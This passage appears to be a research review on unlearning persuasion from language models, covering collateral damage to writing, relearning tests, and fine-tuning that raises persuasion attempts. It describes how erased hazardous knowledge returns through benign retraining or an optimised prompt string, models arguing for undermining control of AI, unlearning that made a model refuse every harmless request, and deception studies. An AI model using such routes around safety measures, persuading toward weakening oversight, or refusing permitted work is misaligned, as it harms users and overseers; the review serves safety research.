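The method is much less useful when the user wants persuasion. A model asked for a letter urging a neighbour to vote would write a similar letter with or without a system prompt, so the filter would discard the item for lack of contrast. A developer could create a contrast by making a neutral leaflet the target for every such request, but the model could learn to produce the leaflet without forgetting how to write the letter.

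Tang and Khanna treat arguing an assigned side as an ability to keep. They wrote 60 prompts that give a model a good reason to say things it may not believe. Ten ask it to debate or play devil's advocate, and the rest cover secrets, role-play, fiction, games and requests such as giving deliberately wrong answers. On the 50 prompts that did not involve keeping secrets, the original models and the versions tested on the full set, including those trained by distillation, each failed at most 3. PACT was not tested on the full set, although it trains the model towards the same answers as distillation.

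The judge checked only whether the model performed the task in role, so the model's speeches could have become less convincing and still passed. But the model kept arguing for its assigned position after its deception had largely disappeared, and there is no sign that it lost the skill of persuasion.

The line between the two behaviours is not always clear in the data. One item in QwQ's forget set is a request for an essay to convince readers that Michael Jackson never died. The original QwQ wrote the essay under a system prompt to follow all instructions. The training target instead states that he died in 2009 and describes the conspiracy theories without endorsing them. On new requests to write or continue false content, distillation reduced the share of responses that contradicted the model's own beliefs from 77.8 to 56.8 per cent on R1 and from 80.5 to 57.3 per cent on QwQ.

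Tang and Khanna distinguish these requests from deceiving a user, because the person asking knows that the content is false. The result shows that a model can become less willing to argue for falsehoods even when few such requests appear in training, but not that the essays it still writes are any less persuasive.

A method aimed at deception would also miss most persuasion, which needs no false statements. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which the evidence must withstand the listener's scrutiny. Honest but selective evidence falls between the two, and a model can present it without asserting anything it holds to be false. An honest model could therefore keep most of its persuasive effect, as the *Levers* experiments suggested.

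Ordinary training can also make a model more likely to attempt persuasion. *Emergent Persuasion* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmless persuasive text, and the model then attempted persuasion more often in most of the categories tested, including on harmful topics. Tang and Khanna's distilled models stayed honest through a hundred honest examples because nothing in those examples rewarded deception. A charity that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own fundraising letters would be training it directly on persuasion, without intending to undo the unlearning.

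## The damage that removing persuasion could do to other writing

After distillation, Tang and Khanna's models failed to follow many of their instructions, though their scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. Unlearning persuasion could similarly damage ordinary writing without much effect on such scores, because explanations, stories and job applications rely on much of what makes a letter convincing. Nobody appears to have measured this damage. Its size would depend on how similar the weight changes for persuasive and ordinary writing are, and a short calculation makes this relationship precise.

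### How a step against one text affects another

For a model with weights w, let F(w) be the average prediction loss (−log p) on the forget texts, and R(w) the same loss on the retain texts. The gradient ∇F is a list showing how fast F rises as each weight increases. Gradient ascent moves the weights a small distance along it, with η setting the step size:

w′ = w + η∇F

For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights. The two losses therefore change by

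F(w′) − F(w) ≈ η⟨∇F, ∇F⟩ = η‖∇F‖²

R(w′) − R(w) ≈ η⟨∇R, ∇F⟩ = η‖∇R‖ ‖∇F‖ cos θ

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. θ is the angle between the gradients. If the cosine is zero, the step does not change the retain loss. If it is positive, forgetting one set of texts makes the model worse at the other.

Suppose, for illustration, that both gradients have a length of 2 and η is 0.01. Each step then raises the forget loss by 0.04. With a cosine of 0.05, as might hold for virology and cookery, the retain loss rises by 0.002. With a cosine of 0.6, it rises by 0.024, twelve times as much. If these values stayed constant, 25 steps would raise the forget loss by 1 and the retain loss by either 0.05 or 0.6. Those rises in retain loss would cut the typical probability of the correct next token by about 5 per cent and 45 per cent respectively.

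Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured this product of gradients while Llama-2-7B unlearned some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Under gradient ascent, the damage to other data closely tracked the forgetting and was at least about as large. It was greatest in the early layers, which the researchers believe hold general knowledge. Gradient ascent causes part of this damage by dividing each token's contribution to the update by the token's current probability, which gives the most weight to tokens the model has already forgotten. Multiplying each contribution by that probability made the damage much smaller than the forgetting.

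A developer can also choose a better direction for each step. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out when a step of limited length can achieve a required amount of forgetting without raising the retain loss. Let q be the required amount as a fraction of the most that a step of that length could achieve. Dividing their condition by the lengths of the gradients shows that damage is unavoidable when

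cos θ > √(1 − q²)

At a cosine of 0.6, a developer could still get 80 per cent of the maximum forgetting from each step without increasing the retain loss, and at 0.95 could get 31 per cent. So entanglement may at first only slow the unlearning.

This offers only limited reassurance about persuasion, because R is an average over whatever texts the developer put in the retain set. A step that leaves the average unchanged can still make encyclopaedia articles slightly better and cover letters much worse. The condition also covers only one small step, and Chen, Niu and colleagues note that the conflict can grow as unlearning continues. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) similarly reports that, along individual directions within a weight matrix where the two gradients conflict strongly, any update that helps one objective must hurt the other. If most of what makes writing persuasive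 lay along such directions, a method that avoided damaging other writing would have to leave it in place.

### The same vaccine trial in an explanation and a letter

In this invented example, a health website explains a vaccine trial: "Researchers gave 15,000 volunteers the vaccine and another 15,000 an injection of salt water. Over six months, 8 people in the vaccine group caught the disease, compared with 160 in the other group. Many people had a sore arm, and some had a fever for a day."

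A woman might use the same facts in a letter to her sister: "You said you wouldn't have it until someone had tested it properly. Thirty thousand people took part, and half of them got salt water. Six months later, 160 of that half had been ill, and 8 of the others. Your arm will probably ache. The clinic is open on Saturday and I can drive you."

Both texts use techniques that a good teacher or technical writer would use without trying to persuade anyone. They describe the comparison before the result, because the numbers mean little without it. They give the number of people who fell ill, which is easier to picture than a percentage. They mention side effects before the reader can ask about them, and they avoid the word "placebo", since the reader may not know it.

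If the letter is in the forget set and the explanation is in the retain set, training would mainly target what only the letter contains: the reference to the sister's own condition, the direct address and the offer of a lift. A model that could no longer write these might write poor appointment reminders and thank-you notes. It could still write the explanation, which might persuade the sister, because much of a model's persuasive effect seems to come from the information it supplies.

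A developer could leave the explanation out of the retain set, so that unlearning also affected its ordering, concrete numbers and answer to an objection. That would probably reduce persuasive effect more, but by making the model worse at explaining things.

Researchers could estimate the overlap before unlearning anything by computing gradients for a few hundred letters and explanations in an openly available model. The letters and explanations would need to cover different subjects, because shared facts alone would raise the cosine similarity between their gradients.

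### When forget and retain material overlap

Standard benchmarks use forget and retain sets that have little in common, which makes unlearning look more precise than it is. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR to test what happens when the material overlaps. In one example, a user asks whether Botox is suitable for treating migraines. Botox is a medicine made from botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon, so it is unclear whether a model that has unlearned bioweapons should answer.

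BLUR mostly uses a simpler kind of overlap, in which one prompt contains a question from the forget set followed by an unrelated question from the retain set. One prompt combined a question about cloning part of a norovirus with a request to state Euler's theorem in number theory. When asked only about the theorem, a model trained to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity gave a roughly correct answer with stray symbols in it. When asked both questions, its answer contained nothing useful about the theorem.

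Hu and colleagues scored each answer by how much of the original model's answer to the retain question reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. They tested five unlearning methods on three sets of material: hazardous knowledge, Harry Potter and famous people. In every case, combining the questions cut the overlap to about half or less of what it was for the retain question alone. For gradient ascent on hazardous knowledge, it fell from 0.23 to 0.06. The researchers give no matching score for the original model. That model may also answer more briefly when asked two questions at once, so unlearning may not account for the whole drop.

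Unlearning also made the answers to ordinary questions worse. In the hazardous-knowledge test, these questions covered college subjects the model was meant to retain, such as astronomy and sociology. The researchers measured the answers' perplexity, which is higher when the original model assigns the text a lower probability. The original model's own answers had a perplexity of 1.4. After unlearning, perplexity ranged from 2.4 to 447, depending on the method. Unlearning Harry Potter did much less harm, raising perplexity from 1.5 to between 1.8 and 2.2.

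Hu and colleagues also put words from the forget set into harmless multiple-choice questions. In a question on abstract algebra, for example, they replaced one wrong answer with "Mpro", the name of a viral protein. These changes lowered the accuracy of a model treated with RMU from 61 to 50 per cent, but hardly affected models treated with the other methods. RMU seems to have made the model react to the vocabulary. If it did the same with persuasive letters, the model could react to words like "you" and "should", which also appear in recipes and safety instructions.

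### Changes in answers to unrelated prompts

Unlearning can change how a model writes even on subjects that don't overlap with what it unlearned. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers before unlearning from its answers afterwards. They applied unlearning to four models, targeting the hazardous knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark, and tested the classifiers on new questions, including general-knowledge questions from MMLU and open-ended prompts from the UltraChat chat dataset.

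RMU lowered Yi-34B's MMLU score by less than two points. But a classifier could tell from the text alone whether an answer came from the unlearned Yi, with 96 per cent accuracy on MMLU questions and 87 per cent on UltraChat prompts. Guessing would be right half the time. For the much smaller Zephyr-7B, the classifier did little better than guessing on either set. Its accuracy for the two middle-sized models was in between, but size may not be the reason, because all four models came from different families. With NPO, the classifiers were about 99 per cent accurate for every model.

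A detectable change in a model's writing may be harmless. After RMU, Yi's answers to MMLU questions were about as fluent as the original model's, as measured by how predictable they were to another language model. The difference could lie in harmless features such as word choice or formatting. NPO did more obvious harm. After NPO, Yi answered an ordinary question with a string of meaningless placeholder tokens.

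Unlearning can also produce specific new behaviours. In *Beyond forgetting* (2026), Dang, Nguyen and colleagues replaced RMU's random direction with directions that represent particular concepts. They found each direction by training a linear probe to separate two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. They pushed the model's activations on WMDP's forget texts along that direction, with Wikipedia text as the retain set.

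Using a direction associated with refusal made Llama-3-8B refuse 100 per cent of a set of harmless requests, up from 4 per cent, while its MMLU score fell only from 63.8 to 62.5. Using a direction associated with positive sentiment made Zephyr label 45 per cent of negative sentences as positive, up from 13 per cent. Both tasks were unrelated to the biology and cybersecurity texts in the forget set.

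Random directions usually had small effects on these tasks, but not always. In one run on Mistral-7B, the unlearned model gave invalid answers (neither "positive" nor "negative") to 93 per cent of the positive sentences in the sentiment test, while the original model gave none. In a separate run with a random direction, only 0.5 per cent of its answers to the negative sentences were invalid. A developer who had tested one version of an unlearned model could not assume that another run of the same procedure would produce a model that behaved the same way.

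Dang and colleagues also tried removing a direction from the activations on the forget texts. When they removed a direction associated with worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82 to 1 per cent when the prompt contained worked examples, even though the forget texts were about biology and cybersecurity. Removing a direction associated with persuasion might also affect far more than the texts used in training. That could help the unlearning spread across subjects. But a probe that separates persuasive letters from neutral ones might also detect warmth or direct address, and the effects of removing those would spread just as widely.

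### Why MMLU scores can hold up while the prose gets worse

Most of these experiments used MMLU to check for collateral damage. The usual scoring method requires no writing at all. It takes a question with four options and counts as the model's answer

the letter a among A, B, C and D with the highest p(a | question)

The score depends only on the order of the four probabilities. Suppose a model's probabilities are 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and unlearning divides each by 100. The score stays the same, although the model would now begin its reply with something else 99 per cent of the time. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) criticises this scoring method and proposes having a language model judge the readability and logic of full answers.

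The NPO models tested by Chen, Pal and colleagues did much better on multiple-choice questions than in writing. Zephyr still scored 48 per cent on MMLU, nearly twice the score expected from guessing, but answered a question about economic growth with "Solution: The, and, in a,". Yi scored 42 per cent, but its written answers to MMLU questions shared almost no words with the original model's.

Unlearning persuasion might leave a model that writes correct, well-formed sentences but puts the main point last, picks dull examples or doesn't adapt its writing to the reader. This damage would be harder to spot than gibberish, because it wouldn't change the model's answers to multiple-choice questions or its scores on most automatic measures of fluency.

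### Existing tests of writing after unlearning

Researchers check the text that unlearned models write mainly for signs of collapse. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) measures how varied a text's two-word and three-word sequences are. This measure detects the repetitive output of gradient ascent, but a random list of words would score very well. *CRISP* (2025) tests fluency on continuations of at most 50 tokens, which are shorter than the letter about the vaccine.

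Other papers use a language model as the judge. In *ReLearn* (2025), GPT-4o rates answers for fluency and relevance on five-point scales. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) adds a score for made-up information, and its judge gives clear refusals the highest marks for relevance. *ICU-Bench* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, found that short answers mostly became less fluent as the models unlearned successive batches of material. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) uses AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, to check whether answers remain fluent and coherent.

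Tests of instruction following are fairly common, and they can reveal problems like context blindness if the prompts include system instructions. Few tests cover longer writing, and there appears to be no published study in which people compared stories, letters or essays from a model before and after unlearning.

The closest work to unlearning a way of writing is *Antislop* (2025), which trains models to stop using stock phrases that they repeat much more often than people do. It reports "negligible measurable quality loss" on its own scoring scheme. This suggests that removing the clichés of fundraising emails would do little damage to a model's other writing, but a model can avoid them all and still argue well.

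### A test battery for ordinary writing

A better test would compare the original and unlearned models on several kinds of writing that use persuasion to different degrees. The developer would have to decide in advance which losses count as damage.

| Kind of writing | Example task | Readers | What a worse text would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Shorten a council report to 150 words | People who know the report | Collateral damage |
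| Explanation | Tell a patient how researchers tested a vaccine | General readers | Collateral damage |
| Fiction | Write a scene in which a daughter talks her father out of selling the farm | Fiction readers | Collateral damage |
| Cover letter | Apply for a job using a given CV | Recruiters | Depends on the developer's aim |
| Legal argument | Argue a tenant's side in a dispute over a deposit | Lawyers | Depends on the developer's aim |
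| Appeal | Ask neighbours to donate to a food bank | General readers | Possible success |

Each reader would choose the better of two unlabelled texts, written by the two models for the same task and shown in random order. The prompts should supply the necessary facts, so that readers judge the writing and not the model's knowledge. They should also fix the length, because people tend to favour longer replies. A third model, trained for the same number of steps on only the retain set, would show how much of any damage came from further training in general.

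If the two models wrote equally well, readers would prefer each about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference that differs from one half by δ, each kind of writing needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ²

independent comparisons. That is 196 if readers prefer the original 60 per cent of the time, and 784 if they prefer it 55 per cent of the time. All six kinds together would need about 4,700 comparisons to detect the smaller difference. The comparisons should cover many different tasks, since a thousand opinions on one cover letter say little about cover letters in general.

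The fiction task would be especially informative because a model that cannot construct a persuasive case might have the father change his mind for no reason, and readers would notice the weak scene even if every sentence was fluent. The appeals would also need an attitude experiment of the kind used to measure persuasion, because readers may prefer one letter even if both persuade them equally.

### Whether removal is the right tool for a legitimate skill

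Even a method that removed only persuasion would remove it for everyone who uses the model, including doctors writing to patients who have missed a screening, charities asking for money, and defence lawyers arguing for their clients. Whether the persuasion is acceptable depends on who is writing, to whom, and whether the claims are true. The same appeal for flood victims might be honest from one sender and fraudulent from another.

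Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that removing dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of weapons and cybersecurity, could damage a model's harmless abilities. They argue that capabilities are harder to remove than facts because they arise from combinations of knowledge spread throughout a model, much of it harmless. They also warn that removing the ability to produce harmful content could weaken a model's grasp of context and nuance in related, harmless areas. It might create blind spots too, since a model that knows less about security flaws may be worse at avoiding them. They offer arguments rather than measurements, and they do not discuss persuasion. But persuasion fits their description of a capability well, and a model that had lost it might also be less able to warn a user about a manipulative email, although recognising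 manipulation and producing it are different abilities.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, describes unlearning as "non-contextual removal" and proposes checking the user instead. A provider would sort sensitive outputs into categories and require suitable proof of identity or qualifications for each. In biology, basic knowledge would stay open to everyone, some laboratory protocols would require an identity check, and the most sensitive topics would require a biosafety certificate. The proposal is untested, but Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries.

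Access controls can take account of context, which unlearning cannot do, but like structured access they suit virology better than persuasion. A provider could check a lawyer's licence, but there is no licence for applying for a job or writing to a neighbour. Verifying someone's identity also does little to show whether their letter is honest. Wybitul accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless uses also need, and persuasion seems to be an example. The controls might work better for a narrower activity, such as writing thousands of personalised political messages, where a provider could ask who the customer is and what the messages are for.

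Not every model needs to persuade, and this is the best reply to the dual-use objection. A hospital may use a model only to turn doctors' notes into standard codes, and a software company may use one only to find bugs. The retain set can then consist of examples of that job, and it doesn't matter if the model gets worse at writing cover letters. Removing persuasion would also give some protection if someone tricked the model into arguing with its users.

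Wybitul considers a similar arrangement, where a provider trains separate models with different abilities and sends each user to the appropriate one. This would resist attacks well, because the restricted knowledge would be absent from the model. He rejects it as impractical because a provider might have to maintain dozens of versions. Two might be enough if persuasion were the only ability being restricted.

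The reply also applies to models whose weights a developer releases, since access controls no longer work once someone has downloaded them. However, people download general-purpose models partly to write with them, so damage to other writing matters as much for those models as before. The reply is strongest for released models with a narrow purpose, such as programming. Even there, the benefit depends on which other models are available, because a propagandist can choose a free one that writes better.

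## Relearning tests: whether an erased skill comes back after brief training

People who download a released model and train it further might restore an ability that its developer tried to remove, even without meaning to. To measure this risk, researchers run relearning tests, in which they give an unlearned model a little more training and see how much of the lost ability returns. Current unlearning methods mostly do badly on these tests, and facts often come back after training on text that doesn't contain them. Results for persuasion would be harder to interpret, because text that brings the skill back can also teach it from scratch.

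### The logic of the test

A model that has lost an ability should need about as much training to regain it as a model that never had it would need to learn it. If the ability returns after much less training, it was probably still in the weights and unlearning had only suppressed it.

Early relearning tests counted the training steps or examples that a model needed to recover. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that without a baseline, nobody can tell whether recovery after 50 steps, for example, is fast. A developer can also raise the count by designing a method that slows retraining without removing any information.

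They define removal by what the weights reveal about a fact. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the year had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact completely if nobody could tell from the new weights which year was correct:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the original model's weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one quantity by knowing another.

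Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it experimentally. They divided a set of facts into five groups of 157, made the model unlearn all five, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. One set of facts consisted of the years of major twentieth-century events. Learning the date of one event hardly helps a model guess the date of another, so a large improvement on the fifth group suggests that those dates were still in the weights.

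They tested Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They compared the unlearned model with the original after giving both the same retraining:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after retraining

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. This ratio can somewhat overstate recovery, because a model that only guessed on four-option questions would still score 25 per cent. If the original model scored 80 per cent, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31 per cent, which is still far below 88 per cent.

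Deeb and Roger also taught the model random birthdays and then made it unlearn them. Their results suggest that unlearning can look more robust on facts added this way than on facts from the original training. An experiment that first trained a model to be persuasive and then removed the added skill might therefore overstate how well unlearning works.

### Harmless text that restores forgotten material

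A few months earlier, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, had shown that retraining can bring back forgotten material even when the retraining text doesn't contain it. They called this benign relearning. They required that the retraining text alone not be enough to answer the test questions, since otherwise the model might simply be learning the answers.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the Harry Potter books, made it unlearn them, and then retrained it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the retrained model answered "Hermione Granger". In this experiment and a similar one on fictitious authors, retraining brought back the missing names or titles more than 70 per cent of the time if the unlearning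 had been light. More thorough unlearning made recovery harder. In a test on hazardous biology, retraining on general paragraphs based on public articles also restored relevant answers.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to associations between pieces of knowledge. In a simplified model, relearning one word helped to bring back another if the two had often appeared together in the training data. This suggests that retraining on text about a related subject should restore the most. BLUR, the benchmark with overlapping forget and retain questions, seemed to confirm this, as more forgotten material returned when the retraining text was closer in subject.

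Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, question that result. BLUR's retraining sets differed in size, so models retrained on larger sets received more training. BLUR also measured recovery at a fixed point, although recovery often peaked earlier and then declined. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as descriptions of Harry.

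The researchers suspected that the form of the retraining sentences mattered more than their subject. To test this, they made a model unlearn ten of TOFU's fictitious authors, retrained it on one of two sets of questions, and checked whether it could again give those authors' full names. A typical test question asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One retraining set had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other had questions worded like the test questions that asked for the full names of different authors.

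The researchers measured similarity of form with

similarity = 1 − (fewest single-character edits that turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

For example, turning "cat" into "cart" takes one edit, and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 0.75. Questions in the same form had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for questions about the same authors.

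Training on the questions in the same form restored more names under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a small amount of training on questions about strangers restored the forgotten authors' names, but training on questions about the authors themselves restored nothing, even though some of those questions contained their names.

Nearly every answer began with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", and measurements of the loss showed that unlearning suppressed that phrase more than the name that followed it. Retraining on other authors seems to have brought the names back by making the phrase probable again. To prevent this, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, retraining no longer brought the names back. The model also needed fewer steps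 to forget and did less badly on other questions.

The form of the texts could matter a great deal in a persuasion experiment. If every text in the forget set were a letter that opened with a greeting and closed with a request, the model might mainly unlearn that layout. Training it on invitations to a street party could then restore its ability to write campaign letters. A forget set that included speeches, product reviews and conversational replies would reduce this risk. However, rewording worked in the paper because the name stayed the same in every version. Persuasive texts on different subjects have no such constant, and the features they share, such as well-chosen facts in a sensible order, also appear in good explanations.

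### Gauss-Newton unlearning and further training

More precise unlearning does not necessarily last longer. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, developed a method called K-FADE that changes a model's other answers less than earlier methods do. Where gradient ascent moves the weights along the forget gradient ∇F, K-FADE uses

w′ = w + ηG⁻¹∇F

G is a large table, estimated from the retain set, that shows how strongly changes in the weights alter the model's predictions on retain texts. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step smaller in directions that strongly affect those predictions. Suppose changing either of two weights would raise the forget loss equally fast, but G is 4 for the first and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. K-FADE then moves the first weight only a quarter as far as the second. G is too large to store,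 so the researchers use a compact approximation.

On Zephyr-7B, K-FADE reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3 to 30.1 per cent, about as much as RMU and ELM, another recent method. On 30,000 general instructions, it changed the probabilities of the model's answers, on average, about 45 per cent less than RMU did.

McKinney and colleagues then trained each unlearned model for 200 more steps, with the original model as a control. With all three methods, the models regained nearly all their lost accuracy in biology. Training on Wikipedia text was enough to return the models treated with RMU and ELM to their original scores. K-FADE resisted Wikipedia text better, but it also failed after training on harmless virology and biology papers.

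The researchers found a partial remedy for developers who keep control of the weights. They saved the change that unlearning had made and added it again after the further training:

w_new = w_retrained + (w_unlearned − w_original)

This lowered the biology scores again, even for models retrained on part of the forget set, and it worked best with K-FADE. A company that lets customers train its models through an online service could do this after each customer's training. For persuasion, this would conflict with what some customers want. If a charity had paid to train the model on its fundraising letters, the company would be cancelling part of that training. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave this step out.

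Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the quick return in *Erase or Hide?*. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the answer's probability changed with that activation. A positive result means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one means it suppresses it. Most unlearning methods strengthened the negative contributions much more than they weakened the positive ones. The neurons that supported the answer were largely intact, so retraining only had to disturb the ones that suppressed it. Similarly, the unlearned models in the deception experiments still detected the pressure to deceive and then counteracted it late in the network.

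Yang and colleagues limited the growth of negative contributions by adding a penalty to the unlearning loss. They tested this method, SSIUU, on facts about celebrities that two models with 3 billion weights had unlearned. The table shows the percentage of forgotten questions that each model answered correctly after retraining on either 1,000 general instructions or a tenth of the forget set that did not include those questions. Before retraining, the models answered none correctly.

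| Method | Llama, other forgotten facts | Llama, general instructions | Qwen, other forgotten facts | Qwen, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 23.8 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 |

SSIUU did best in every column, though on Qwen its score rose to 29.4 per cent when the retraining used three-tenths of the forget set. Random answers would be right about a third of the time, so a rise in the table from zero to 15 or 20 per cent may not mean that any knowledge returned. The high scores after gradient ascent and RMU are much harder to explain by guessing.

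### When retraining teaches the ability

If a skill returns after retraining, that is evidence it was only suppressed, provided the retraining did not teach the model what the test measures. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that researchers often cannot rule out such teaching. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on unseen questions rose significantly, although it could never have known the answers. The questions apparently contained patterns that made the right option easier to guess. An unlearned model could improve in the same way, and researchers would mistake this for recovered knowledge.

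The results also depend on how researchers determine which answer a model chooses. After retraining, the unlearned models recovered most of their accuracy on hazardous biology when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. When they compared the probabilities of the written answers instead, accuracy did not recover in the same way, especially for models treated with NPO. Retraining also tended to need fewer examples when they were in the same format as the unlearning data.

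A prompt can add information too. An earlier study found a string of 100 tokens that made an unlearned model answer about 55 per cent of nearly 1,300 biology questions correctly. Choosing among four options takes 2 bits, so those answers amount to about 1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits. Each token came from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which gives 15 bits per token and 1,500 bits in all, so the string could in principle have held the answers itself. Feng and colleagues showed that this was a realistic concern by finding a string that raised the accuracy of a model that had not undergone unlearning from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

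They recommend that evaluations add as little information as possible, state how much they allow, and test a model in the different ways people will use it. Their experiments covered only a few methods and standard academic benchmarks, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Some results are difficult to explain as new learning. Feng and colleagues cite a test in which an RMU model scored 29.9 per cent on hazardous biology, then 62.4 per cent after training on five examples from the retain set, compared with 64.4 per cent for the original model. Five harmless texts could not have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions, though they might have restored its ability to pick an option. When the erased material is a body of facts, researchers can therefore largely rule out new learning by choosing the retraining text carefully.

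The same solution does not work for persuasion. Deeb and Roger's test requires facts that cannot be inferred from one another, and they considered the original WMDP questions unsuitable partly because some of them tested skills. A skill by definition carries over between tasks, so learning to write a good letter about voting helps a model write one about vaccination. However persuasive texts were divided into groups, retraining on one group would teach the model something that the test measures.

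Any fluent model would also keep the ingredients of persuasion, so a few hundred persuasive letters might teach it to combine them again even if the skill had truly been removed. The same letters might restore a skill that had only been suppressed, and the final scores would look alike in both cases. Researchers also can't repeat the count that Feng and colleagues made for the biology questions, because persuasion has no list of correct answers from which to calculate how much information the skill contains.

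### Persuasion attempts after fine-tuning on harmless arguments

*Emergent Persuasion* shows how much training on persuasive text can change a model that has never unlearned anything. The experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 600 claims in six categories. For each claim, a simulated user expressed strong doubt, and another language model judged whether Qwen's reply tried to persuade the user that the claim was true. The usual version of this test instructs the model to persuade, but the researchers removed that instruction to see whether the model would try to persuade unprompted.

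They first tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations without changing its weights. To find a direction for persuasion, they used 36 pairs of examples from the test's data, each with one reply that attempted persuasion and one that did not. Adding this direction at single layers, and then at every layer, did not reliably increase persuasion attempts. Directions for being evil, flattering the user or making things up did not either.

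The persuasion direction should have had an advantage, because it came from the same topics as the test. But 36 pairs may be too few to find a good direction, and a direction that doesn't increase persuasion when added might still reduce it when removed.

Fine-tuning had much larger effects. The researchers used a dataset of 1,294 arguments about 56 claims on subjects that are neither malicious nor strongly polarised. They left out 280 arguments that the dataset's creators had deliberately made deceptive. Each training example had a claim as the user's message and an argument for it as the model's reply. The table shows how often the model attempted persuasion before and after this training.

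| Kind of claim | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23 | 59 |
| Harmless opinions | 59 | 72 |
| Undermining control, such as ignoring legal limits on AI | 25 | 33 |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0 | 4 |
| Controversial issues | 78 | 77 |

Attempts also rose for harmless facts, where they had started at 91 per cent. In one conversation, the user doubted that freshly squeezed juice tastes better than bottled juice. The original model mentioned points in favour of each, while the fine-tuned model insisted that fresh juice was better. The fine-tuned model also argued for some claims about harming people, although its training data contained no such arguments. The rise from 0 to 4 per cent represents only a few replies, since each category had about 100 claims on average.

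The content of the training text also mattered. After the researchers trained another copy of Qwen on replies in the style of a stereotypical villain, it attempted persuasion on 70 per cent of conspiracy claims and 82 per cent of clearly harmful ones, but its rate for true and harmless claims fell from 91 to 6 per cent.

These figures count attempts to persuade, and no one measured whether the replies changed anybody's mind. The fine-tuned model may have argued no better than the original. Its training examples taught it to answer claims with arguments, which is a change in propensity rather than skill. The evidence also comes from one model, one persuasive dataset and one training run, with a model as judge. The judge counted only arguments for the claim, so a model that argued against a conspiracy theory scored the same as one that stayed neutral. Total attempts may therefore have risen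 more than the table shows.

The main lesson for relearning tests is that training can also substantially change an unmodified model. Suppose that a developer reduced persuasion attempts on conspiracy claims to 5 per cent, and that training on a set of arguments then raised them to 59 per cent. The increase would not prove that the old tendency had been hidden in the weights, because training on the same arguments can raise an unmodified model's rate from 23 to 59 per cent. The result for deception was clearer, because training on ten examples affected the unlearned models more than the originals.

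### A small model trained to persuade other models

Training can also make a model more successful at persuasion, at least when the listener is another language model. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and those that earn a reward become more likely. The model argued for claims taken from online debates and similar sources. Its reward depended on how far a larger Llama model moved towards the claim on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

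The table shows the average change in the listener's position over three rounds of conversation. For the trained persuader, it shows the better of the results from two training algorithms. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, was the strongest persuader in the study.

| Listener | Small Llama before training | Small Llama after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
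| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

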